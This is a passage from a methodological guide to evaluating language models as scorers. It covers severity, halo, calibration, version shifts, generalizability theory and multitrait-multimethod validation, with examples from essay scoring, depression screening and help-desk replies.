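Severe models have negative differences here but positive values on the study's logit scale. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their average scores are 149 points apart. Anyone choosing a model by correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which is one of the most severe.

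The human ENEM scores came from raters on essay-practice websites, and nothing is known about the individual raters. Those scores affect any claim about how far a model is from "the human standard", but not the 219-point span between models.

On the ASAP essays, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while the averages of 11 models were spread over 15–33% of it. The highest and lowest of 11 raters will naturally be further apart than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation of the models' severities was 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters. All 11 models were more severe than the trained raters on all four essay tasks.

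Severity also depended on the prompt and the scoring format. Rewording the Portuguese rubric mostly preserved the models' ranking by severity (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one did not (0.56). When the models gave one overall ENEM score instead of five sub-scores, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A severity correction measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

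The models also appeared to compress the ENEM scale, averaging 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. These large differences are probably exaggerated, because the check with two independent raters, which was possible only on ASAP, showed clear compression on only two of the four tasks. Compression was absent on one of the others and reversed on a long narrative task.

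#### Shares of the variance and the null results

Differences between essays accounted for 57% of the variance in the models' ENEM scores. Differences in the models' severity accounted for 17%, and their disagreements about particular essays for 14%. Variation between repeated runs of the same model contributed 8%, the essay question 3.5% and differences in how models treated particular questions 1%. The sample deliberately included essays from across the range of human scores, so these shares could differ in an ordinary batch of essays.

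Repeated runs varied so little that nine models needed only one run to reach a repeat reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. However, averaging more runs makes a severe model's scores more consistent without making them less severe. Sunkavalli had also predicted that repeated scoring would make the models as accurate as a second trained rater. The best model matched that accuracy on only one of the four ASAP tasks, so the study reports the prediction as unsupported.

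Another registered test checked whether correcting for severity would change which model agreed best with people. The correction produced 16 reversals between pairs of models, but the largest difference in kappa was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could not have detected effects smaller than 0.107. Severity clearly matters for a pass mark, but the audit does not show that it matters for choosing between models.

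#### The halo comparison that reversed

The registered halo test compared the models' residual correlations on ENEM with those of the trained ASAP raters. These averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the human raters, a difference that just passed the study's threshold for greater halo in models. But the two groups had scored different essays on different traits.

Sunkavalli then had the models score the separate traits on the two ASAP tasks that had human trait scores, and analysed people and models together. The models' median halo was 0.19 on the first task and 0.37 on the second. The human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first task, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. This reversed the earlier result, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either task.

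Adding the models to the analysis had by itself raised the human figures from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. Residual correlations therefore mean little outside the analysis that produced them. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges ordering the second check only after knowing the first result.

Scoring each competency in a separate call had a clearer effect. In a test of six inexpensive models on 125 ENEM essays, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell in five of the six models. This directly supports using separate calls to score accuracy, clarity and empathy. Like the calibration and monitoring tests below, this test was an addition to the registered plan, so it needs replication.

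#### Calibration with anchor essays

Sunkavalli corrected the models' scores using anchor essays, which have known human scores, and then measured the root-mean-square error against human scores on 400 other essays. Without correction, the error averaged 191 points. Subtracting each model's mean difference reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear equating, which fits a straight line from model scores to human scores, reduced it to 154 with 100 anchors, though with so few essays its advantage over subtracting the mean difference could be due to chance.

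These gains are close to the limit. The human ENEM scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. With an average correlation of 0.515, the smallest error that a straight-line correction can achieve is

180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154

Linear equating had already reached that figure, so more anchor essays would hardly help. Improving on it would require a model that ranked the essays more like human raters do.

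A third method, equipercentile equating, gave the models' scores the same distribution as the human scores and had an error of 178. Matching the two spreads would be enough to explain this error, because at a correlation of 0.515 it gives 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177. Sunkavalli instead attributes the error to overfitting.

The remaining error has large effects at a pass mark. When the pass mark was 600 points, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's. Correcting for Nova Lite's mean difference from the human scores cut that share to 10%, but another 16% now passed by its score and failed by the human score. The two scores therefore still disagreed on about a quarter of the essays.

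#### Changes between versions

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, and average severity changed in all of them by more than chance could explain.

| Change | Shift in average ENEM score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

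The direction varied even within the Sonnet family. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would have dropped by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, with no change in the students' writing. Anchoring each version separately on 100 essays removed the drop on average, although the correction for a single school would typically be off by about 7 points.

Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement with people, so users who tracked only kappa would miss them. But kappa changed in four of the five pairs. Tracking severity was still more efficient than tracking kappa. The proposed monitor has both versions score the same 20 essays and tests whether the average difference is zero, which requires no new human ratings. It detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but needed about 100 essays to detect the 19-point shift.

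The old version's scores have to be saved before the update. The provider ended access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so only 11 models scored the English essays.

### Disagreement about particular items

A mean difference across all items does not show which ones cause problems. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for those items in 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open language models rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. For each summary and trait, they then calculated the average distance between the actual ratings and those the corresponding Rasch model predicted, which they call "residual hardness".

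The models' and human raters' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but their hardness values correlated at only 0.15. Consistency, which requires checking the summary against the article, was hard for the models to rate in 75% of summaries, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was more often hard for people (57%, compared with 35% for the models). When Cong and colleagues compared only the three expert raters with the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness.

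The low correlations for hardness are weaker evidence than they appear, because each hardness value is an average of at most 17 noisy deviations, which lowers the correlation. The models also had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might rate consistency better. The differences between traits are more persuasive, because they remained when Cong and colleagues changed the panels and the analysis. Of the help-desk traits, accuracy most resembles consistency, since the rater has to check a reply against something else. The model's accuracy scores may therefore need more human review than its clarity scores.

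The Bridge model tries to explain the disagreements instead of only locating them. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people's opinion of an answer has a position on a hidden scale, and that the language model's position for the same answer is

Z_model = β × Z_human + γ × X

X is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and γ is the extra weight the language model gives it. If γ for length is −0.4, an answer one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.4 units lower on the model's scale than people's opinion of it would predict.

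To fit this equation, Maia Polo and colleagues obtain the language model's probability for each possible score, either directly or from 50 repeated runs. They convert these probabilities into one position per answer, then use a regression to predict the human ratings from that position and the features. If a feature improves the prediction, people and the language model appear to weigh it differently.

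They tested six models on 2,780 chatbot answers rated on five levels and on 5,000 comparisons between two answers. γ for length was negative for all six models in both datasets, ranging from −0.39 to −0.83 for the ratings. People therefore seemed to value length more than the models did, contrary to the common finding that models favour long answers. In the comparisons, people also gave more credit than the models did for creative, engaging answers, and less for bold text.

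The length result could also come from random errors in the model's scores, which the equation has no term for. If people like longer answers and the model's score is a noisy guide to their opinion, length will improve the prediction even when the model gives length the same weight as people do. Noise would be a weaker explanation for the bold text result if people also like bold text, because it would push γ in the opposite direction. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a wrong equation can distort the estimates, and they call their results associations because they did not alter the answers.

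The method can also correct scores without using any features. Given 20 to 320 human ratings, it predicted the remaining ratings better than the models' raw output did.

### Fixed cut-offs for acceptable agreement

Companies often want a cut-off for deciding whether a model is good enough. In automated essay scoring, the best-known cut-offs come from a framework that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service published in 2012. Under this framework, the correlation and quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores should each be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the figures for two human raters. The mean difference between machine and human scores should be no more than 0.15 standard deviations. The figure of 0.70 comes from the idea that the machine should account for about half the variance in human scores (0.70² = 0.49).

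Some newer cut-offs are specific to language models. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a correlation of 0.80 or more "very strong", and passes a model if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The models that passed had kappas of 0.781 to 0.816. The rule would also reject a model whose kappa was more than one standard deviation above the human average.

A cut-off chosen in advance prevents a company from explaining away a disappointing result, but the same number can be too strict for one set of items and too lax for another. On one ASAP task, the two trained raters correlated only 0.62 with each other, while the best model correlated 0.69 with one of them. A cut-off of 0.70 would reject both the model and a trained rater. The rule based on human agreement avoids this problem by comparing the model's correlation with the correlation between the human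 raters.

The distribution of the scores also affects measures of agreement. Suppose that two raters look for dismissive replies among 200. Both flag the same 2 replies, each flags 4 that the other does not, and they agree that the remaining 190 are fine. They agree on 96% of the replies, but unweighted Cohen's kappa is only 0.31. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, as it does by design in its validation sets. In the example above, however, the low kappa is informative, because the raters agree on only 2 of the 10 replies that either flagged.

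Raw agreement can be even more misleading. On one set of chatbot answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that constant scores, given without reading the answers, matched 60% of the human labels exactly, while three language models matched between 39% and 55%.

Correlation cut-offs also do not detect differences in severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, every model except Nova 2 Lite would fail the rule about mean differences on the ENEM essays. Nova 2 Lite's 23-point gap is about 0.13 standard deviations, but its correlation of 0.50 is among the lower ones, and it too would fail the 0.70 rule.

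The help desk should therefore set its limits in advance for each use of the scores. To choose replies for staff training, it mainly needs scores that rank the replies correctly, so it could require a Spearman correlation close to the one between its human raters. To report average empathy each month, it needs the mean difference between the model's and the human raters' scores to be small and stable from month to month. If it makes decisions at a threshold, it needs to test agreement at that threshold separately. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, calculates kappa at the pass mark because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement there.

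Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend publishing the full table of model scores against human scores along with any single coefficient. They also recommend reporting the rating scale, how the analysis treated ties and refusals to score, the share of items that received a score, and the level at which the results were averaged. Readers can use the full table to calculate agreement at other thresholds.

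## Separating the item's share of a score from the choice of model and prompt

The comparisons so far are between human scores and those from one model with one prompt, but the help desk could have picked another model or worded the prompt differently. If an equally sensible model and prompt would have given a 2 for empathy to a reply that got a 4, the company can't treat the 4 as a fact about the reply. Generalizability theory is a way to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the items and how much from the choice of model and prompt. Lee Cronbach, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity, set out the theory with colleagues in a 1972 book.

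### Facets and variance components

Generalizability theory splits the single error term of classical test theory by source. Any condition that could have been different, such as the model or the wording of the prompt, is a facet. In a crossed design, every model scores every reply with every wording, and each score is a sum of parts:

score = overall average + reply + model + wording + (reply × model) + (reply × wording) + (model × wording) + residual

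The model part is the model's general severity or leniency. The reply × model part is any further severity or leniency a model shows towards particular replies, for example if one model gives extra credit for apologies. The model × wording part covers wordings that make one model more lenient than another. The residual holds the three-way interaction and random noise, which are inseparable with only one score per combination.

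A variance component is the variance of one of these parts, and software estimates all of them from the table of scores. In the simplest design, raters are the only facet, and k raters score every reply. The variance of the replies' average scores is then slightly larger than the reply component, because it includes 1/k of the residual variance. Subtracting that amount gives the reply component. Larger designs follow the same logic. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crossed 300 writers with two tasks and 24 versions of an automated essay scorer, which gave 14,400 scores and 15 components. Chance can make the estimate of a small component negative, and analysts then set it to zero.

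Dependability, often written Φ, is the item's share of the variance in the final score:

dependability = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

The error variance is the sum of all the other components, each divided by the number of conditions the score averages over. A second measure, the generalizability coefficient, leaves the components for model, wording and model × wording out of the error variance, because these effects shift every reply's score equally and so don't change the ranking. When raters are the only facet, dependability is the intraclass correlation for agreement, and the generalizability coefficient is the intraclass correlation for consistency.

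### What averaging over models and wordings buys

Suppose that the help desk has several models score the 200 replies for empathy with several wordings of the prompt, and finds these components:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Reply | 0.45 |
| Model | 0.20 |
| Wording | 0.05 |
| Reply × model | 0.12 |
| Reply × wording | 0.03 |
| Model × wording | 0.05 |
| Residual | 0.10 |

The components add up to 1.00, so a score from one model with one wording has a dependability of 0.45. If the company averages over three models and three wordings, the error variance is

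0.20/3 + 0.05/3 + 0.12/3 + 0.03/3 + 0.05/9 + 0.10/9 = 0.15

and dependability rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

| Models | Wordings | Dependability | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Averaging over ten prompt wordings with one model helps less than averaging over three models with one wording, because the single model's severity and its tendency to score particular replies higher or lower than other models do remain in the average. Even with unlimited wordings, the item's share of a score from one model could not exceed 0.45 / 0.77 = 0.58. A company that wants to keep a single model can instead measure its severity on the calibration slice and subtract it. This removes the 0.20 due to severity but leaves the 0.12 due to how that model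 scores particular replies.

These coefficients depend on what was rated and which conditions the study sampled. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. Its one trait below 0.80 had a coefficient of 0.60 because nearly everything rated was close to the top of the scale, not because the raters disagreed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three types of prompt as a sample from a wider set of common strategies, so its results extend only to prompts like those it sampled.

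### Lin's 880 raters of depression

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had 880 raters assess the same 189 interviews. Before talking to an animated virtual interviewer, participants filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores each of eight depression symptoms from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen, and 30.2% of participants had one.

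Lin built the raters by combining 11 open models with five wordings of the instruction and two versions of the transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation). Depending on the wording, the model had to complete the questionnaire for the participant, rate as an experienced psychiatrist, count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported, answer as the participant would, or use every available cue. The models either rated the eight symptoms, in digits or letters, or gave one total. Lin read off the probability of each possible answer instead of having the models write one out, and took either the average or the most likely answer.

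Lin registered the main analysis in advance and later ran it once on 86 new interviews, which had an autonomous interviewer and automatic transcripts.

#### The participant's share

The variance analysis used the 330 raters that summed average symptom ratings.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model × answer format | 15.8% |
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Participant × model | 8.1% |
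| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| All other components | 22.0% |

The choice of model explained almost three times as much of the variance as stable differences between participants. The dependability of a score from one configuration (one model, wording, answer format and transcript version) equals the participants' share of the variance, which is 0.11. In the new interviews, the choice of model explained 26.2% of the variance and stable differences between participants explained 13.0%. The next table shows the effect of averaging, and all its figures average over both versions of the transcript.

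| Models | Wordings | Formats | Dependability | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The figure of 0.11 applies when scores are used as absolute values. A clinic that only wanted to rank its patients would start from 0.37, which is still poor. The result also depends on which raters Lin included, since the instruction to count only explicit symptoms changes the task as well as the wording. But the model's share was still 2.4 times the participant's when Lin kept only the digit formats, and 3.0 times with a single neutral prompt.

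#### Disagreement between acceptable raters

Lin measured accuracy by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a rater gives a higher score to a random participant with a positive screen than to a random participant without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the 880 raters, 540 scored at least 0.70. Two raters drawn at random from these 540 gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants on average, and for the same share in the new interviews. Among 44 raters that Lin considered clinically defensible, disagreement was 31%. It fell to 12% only among the 75 raters that also flagged at least 70% of participants with positive screens and cleared at least 70% of the others.

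Most of this disagreement came from severity, which AUC does not measure. In typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 would screen positive. Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of those 30, while Mistral would flag 80 people and miss one of the 30.

If one rater flags 24 people and another flags 80, they must disagree about at least 56. Using this arithmetic, Lin found that unequal numbers of flags accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. The raters also differed about who was most depressed. When Lin selected the same number of top-scoring people from each of the more accurate raters, two raters still made different decisions about 18% of participants. If a clinic had a fixed number of appointments, switching between two such raters would replace about 30% of the names on its list.

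#### Reversed answer letters

Lin compared a format in which A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day" with one that reversed the letters but kept the same interview and symptom descriptions. Reversing the letters changed the share of participants flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Even when the number flagged was held fixed, the decision changed for 21% of participants.

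The median AUC for summed symptoms was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters, so digits are the safer choice. Adding the psychiatrist's role to the prompt mattered less, changing 7% of decisions. Technical choices outside the prompt could matter more. Running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions.

#### The check against trauma symptoms

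Lin also had the participants' scores on a post-traumatic stress questionnaire. If the raters measured depression specifically, their scores should follow the PHQ-8 more closely than the trauma questionnaire. This was true by a statistically significant margin for only 4% of the raters.

This is weaker evidence against the raters than it looks, because the two questionnaires correlated 0.84 with each other. A rater that correlates 0.60 with the PHQ-8 and picks up nothing else about trauma would still be expected to correlate about 0.60 × 0.84 = 0.50 with the trauma questionnaire. The test therefore has to detect a gap of only 0.10, which overlap between the questions or error in the answers could hide. Lin draws no conclusion about whether the raters can tell the two conditions apart.

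Among participants below the screening threshold, those with more trauma symptoms were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted (a partial rank correlation of 0.36, and 0.23 in the new interviews). Talkative participants were also flagged more often at a given PHQ-8 score. These associations suggest that the ratings reflect something besides the PHQ-8, but not what it is.

#### Recalibration with 40 participants

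Since severity caused most of the disagreement, Lin tried resetting each rater's threshold using the questionnaire results of 40 participants. Lin kept the raters that reached an AUC of 0.70 on those 40, adjusted each rater's threshold so that it flagged about as many of the 40 as had screened positive, and tested the adjusted raters on the remaining participants. Over 200 random splits, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. The results were nearly the same for the new interviews.

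About 70% of the participants did not screen positive, so a rater that flagged nobody would be about 70% accurate. The recalibrated raters were only about five points more accurate, although they found 56% of the positive screens. A different rule, which found at least 80% of the positives among the 40, found 78% among the others but lowered accuracy to 68%.

Disagreement was still 20% with 80 participants instead of 40. A new threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them, so disagreement about the ranking remains. Corrections also did not always work on the new interviews. Subtracting each rater's average error on the first set reduced the median share flagged in the new ones from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had screened positive.

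### The same question with stronger models

Lin's models had between 1 and 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. The larger ones ranked participants better, but the share of participants they flagged still varied by tens of percentage points across configurations. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study does not show whether human raters would have agreed more closely.

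The closest analysis of stronger models is Sunkavalli's audit, in which essays accounted for 57% of the variance and model severity for 17%. One score from one model has a dependability of about 0.57, calculated as for Lin's raters. But the audit's variance analysis did not include prompt wording as a facet, so this figure omits a source of error that Lin counted.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate more than 500 sentences for sentiment and a similar number for toxicity. Each model used three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, which gave 120 raters for each trait. On a scale from 1 to 7, the raters' average scores differed from the human averages by 0.11 points on average. Averaging three models reduced these errors by 35–37%.

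The choice of model and prompt mattered more for toxicity than for sentiment, and people also agreed less about toxicity. Two randomly chosen raters differed by 0.22 points in their average toxicity scores, compared with 0.09 for sentiment. Changing the rating scale moved the average toxicity scores slightly more than changing the model did (0.19 points compared with 0.15), mainly because the models rated toxicity too high on a scale from −3 to 3. The model did largely determine whether a rater scored too high or too low, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff go further and call it the main source of differences.

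These results are much more reassuring than Lin's, but stronger models are only one possible reason. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used sentences written to cover a range of sentiment and toxicity, so the items differed clearly. Judging the tone of a sentence is also easier than inferring two weeks of symptoms from an interview. The study did not estimate variance components, so it has no figure to compare with 0.11.

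In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) gave six models the same task, scoring answers by aspiring school principals about how they would hire teachers. Adding examples and step-by-step explanations to the prompt raised agreement with the average human score by 0.10 across all models taken together, but by at most 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.06 for GPT-5. Stronger models seem to depend less on the details of the prompt, at least when the scoring guide is already thorough.

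A prompting strategy that works well with one model may still be a poor choice for another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the interaction between model and strategy explained 5.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 8.7% for the model and 1.2% for the strategy. For summaries alone, the model explained 43.8%, so an average over tasks can hide a large effect in one of them.

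The facets can also include the task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters when two raters scored two writing tasks per student. More tasks improved both figures, while a third rater added little. The help desk would face the same issue if it used the scores to assess its agents, because it would then be measuring the agent, and the replies would be a facet. Scores from five models on a single reply would be weak evidence of how an agent usually writes.

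### Why consistent scores can mislead

#### Agreement between repeated runs

The easiest check of reliability, running the same prompt again, measures only the noise within one configuration. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same agreement between runs (0.979 and 0.978) on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers. But when the two answers in a pair swapped places, Qwen's verdict changed in 36.7% of cases and Gemini's in 2.0%.

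A model's scores can also agree almost perfectly between runs yet barely correlate with another measure of the same construct. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 organisations and individuals who had each submitted a text and answered survey questions for a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. A large Qwen model scored the texts from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. Intraclass correlations between five runs were 0.994 to 0.996, but the scores correlated only 0.03, 0.18 and 0.10 with the same respondents' survey answers.

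The correlations are probably this low because the two measures captured different things. Random noise cannot explain them when the runs agree so well. The model was asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while respondents were asked in the survey how concerned they were. Someone can mention a risk at length without being very worried about it. Respondents also had reasons to present themselves differently in public. Relative to the other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. The model may therefore have read the texts correctly, but the study shows that its scores cannot substitute for the survey answers.

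#### Internal consistency

Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the answers to several rating questions correlate with one another. When all the questions have equal variance, it is the Spearman–Brown formula applied to questions instead of raters. For example, eight symptom ratings with an average correlation of 0.56 give an alpha of 8 × 0.56 / (1 + 7 × 0.56) = 0.91.

That was the median alpha among Lin's raters. Many would call it excellent, but halo can produce a high alpha even if the general impression is wrong. Across raters, alpha's rank correlation with AUC was 0.02, and −0.06 in the new interviews. Alpha was more informative for comparing configurations of the same model, where the median correlation was 0.51, and 0.34 in the new interviews.

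Zhu explains why alpha and its yes-or-no version, KR-20, cannot isolate the rater. If one model scores everything with one prompt, the rater never varies, so it has no variance component of its own and its errors end up in the other components. Errors it repeats across the questions about one answer look like a real feature of that answer and can raise the coefficient. On the science answers, the model's KR-20 was 0.52, but it would have been about 0.47 if the model's errors had been independent.

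Two other statistics are easy to mistake for accuracy. One is a version of dependability for pass marks, written Φ(λ), which compares squared distances from the pass mark. The other, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates how often a pass or fail matches the result that a much longer checklist would give. Zhu calculated both for the model's verdicts and for the known correct ones, at a pass mark of five out of ten checklist elements:

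| Statistic | Model's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy of the pass or fail | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Φ(λ) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

A scorer that never made a mistake would look slightly worse than the model on both statistics. Zhu also criticises *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. That study varied the prompt, which is the right way to examine the rater, but its reliability figure still depends on how much the rated items differ.

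#### Agreement across rewordings

Agreement across prompt wordings was a better guide to validity in Lin's study. Its rank correlation with AUC was 0.71 across raters and 0.67 in the new interviews, and the corresponding medians within models were 0.67 and 0.59. Agreement between simulated repeat runs also correlated with validity across raters, at 0.76. So repeat runs can be used to identify a poor rater when some raters are very noisy, even though they could not distinguish Qwen from Gemini on JudgeBench.

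Lin then tested whether a configuration could be chosen without human ratings, by taking the one for each model that agreed best with its own rewordings. In the new interviews, the chosen configuration did better than the model's median configuration in 9 of 11 cases, mostly because this method avoided configurations that used answer letters. It did better than a fixed, neutral configuration that used digits in only 5 of 11. Poor agreement across wordings is therefore a reason to distrust a rater, but the measure does not identify the best one.

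The help desk can run this check without new human ratings. If three models score the 200 replies with five wordings, the check needs 3,000 scores for each trait. Three wordings would be too few. In Zhu's simulations of a model that always gave the same score for the same wording, the dependability figures from studies with three wordings averaged 0.87 but mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Five wordings would still give only a rough estimate. The company should report the components for model and wording alongside the coefficient, because the coefficient does not show how large either component is.

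## Building and reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Even if a model's scores barely change when the company rewords the prompt, its scores for accuracy, clarity and empathy may all reflect one overall impression. One way to test for this is a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced it for psychological tests. It works the same way when the traits are qualities of help-desk replies and the methods are a human panel and a language model.

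Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a "trait-method unit", because its scores vary partly with the trait and partly with the way of measuring it. A researcher who measures several traits by only one method cannot isolate the second part, called method variance. In 1920, for example, the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality. He attributed it to the raters' general impression of each teacher, relying on the common-sense judgement that the two qualities could hardly be so closely related. With a second method, a researcher can check how strongly two traits correlate when their scores come from different raters.

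### The help-desk matrix and its four kinds of coefficient

The matrix below uses new invented figures for the 200 replies in the calibration slice. Each human score is the average of two raters' scores, and A, C and E stand for accuracy, clarity and empathy.

| | Human A | Human C | Human E | Model A | Model C | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Human C | 0.40 | (0.75) | | | | |
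| Human E | 0.20 | 0.35 | (0.78) | | | |
| Model A | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.28 | (0.95) | | |
| Model C | 0.42 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.75 | (0.94) | |
| Model E | 0.30 | 0.38 | **0.58** | 0.62 | 0.70 | (0.96) |

- The figures in brackets are reliabilities (same trait, same method).
- The bold figures show how well the human panel and the model agree on each trait (same trait, different methods). Campbell and Fiske called them the validity diagonal.
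- The human panel's scores for different traits correlate between 0.20 and 0.40, and the model's between 0.62 and 0.75 (different traits, same method).
- The other six figures, from 0.28 to 0.42, pair a human score for one trait with a model score for another (different traits, different methods). They serve as a baseline, because the two scores have neither trait nor method in common.

### Campbell and Fiske's four criteria

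The same-trait correlations should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. The lowest, 0.50 for clarity, has a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.60, so all three meet this criterion. When a correlation fails it, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing.

Each same-trait correlation should also exceed the baseline correlations in its row and column. Accuracy, clarity and empathy all meet this standard. Accuracy has a same-trait correlation of 0.60 against a highest baseline of 0.42, and empathy has 0.58 against 0.40. Clarity passes more narrowly, with 0.50 against 0.42. Established tests have failed this standard. Three parts of a test of social intelligence correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, generally less than they did with different kinds of questions about mental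 alertness.

A stricter criterion compares each same-trait correlation with the correlations between that trait and the others within one method. The matrix meets this criterion for the human scores. For example, the human and model scores for clarity correlate 0.50, while human clarity correlates 0.40 with human accuracy and 0.35 with human empathy. Within the model's scores, all six comparisons fail:

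| Trait | Human with model, same trait | Model's score for this trait with its scores for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 and 0.62 |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.70 |
| Empathy | 0.58 | 0.62 and 0.70 |

Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations throughout the matrix. In both the human and the model scores, accuracy and clarity are the most closely related pair, and accuracy and empathy the least. The baseline correlations follow the same order, apart from one tie, so the matrix meets this criterion. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index for this criterion, the correlation between the two methods' lists of trait correlations. Here the index is 0.99, but this is weak evidence because each list has only three correlations.

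Marsh and colleagues also ask whether correlations between different traits are about as strong within one method as within another. At the help desk, these correlations average 0.32 for the human panel and 0.69 for the model, which is another sign of the problem found with the stricter criterion.

### What the failure means

The model's clarity score for a reply is easier to predict from its own accuracy score than from the human panel's clarity score. The model's scores contain some information about the separate traits, because they exceeded the baseline, but something common to all three scores influences them at least as much. The company therefore shouldn't rely on differences among a reply's three scores, for instance by telling an agent that a reply was accurate but cold.

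The common influence could be halo, a preference for long or polished replies, or anything else that affects all three scores, and the matrix does not show which. A real relation between the traits can explain part of the 0.75 correlation between the model's accuracy and clarity scores, but that relation should also appear when the two scores come from different raters, and those correlations are only 0.42 and 0.40.

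Noise in the human scores explains some of the failures. After correction for unreliability, the same-trait correlations are 0.69 for accuracy, 0.60 for clarity and 0.67 for empathy. The model's own correlations become 0.79 between accuracy and clarity, 0.74 between clarity and empathy, and 0.65 between accuracy and empathy. The same-trait correlations for accuracy and empathy now exceed the model's correlation between those two traits, so those two comparisons pass. The four comparisons that involve clarity still fail, so the company should start by revising the anchors for clarity.

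Campbell and Fiske considered failing this criterion typical of research on individual differences, and some of their examples were much worse than the help-desk example. In one study from 1934, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated 0.63 to 0.78 with one another, but each correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

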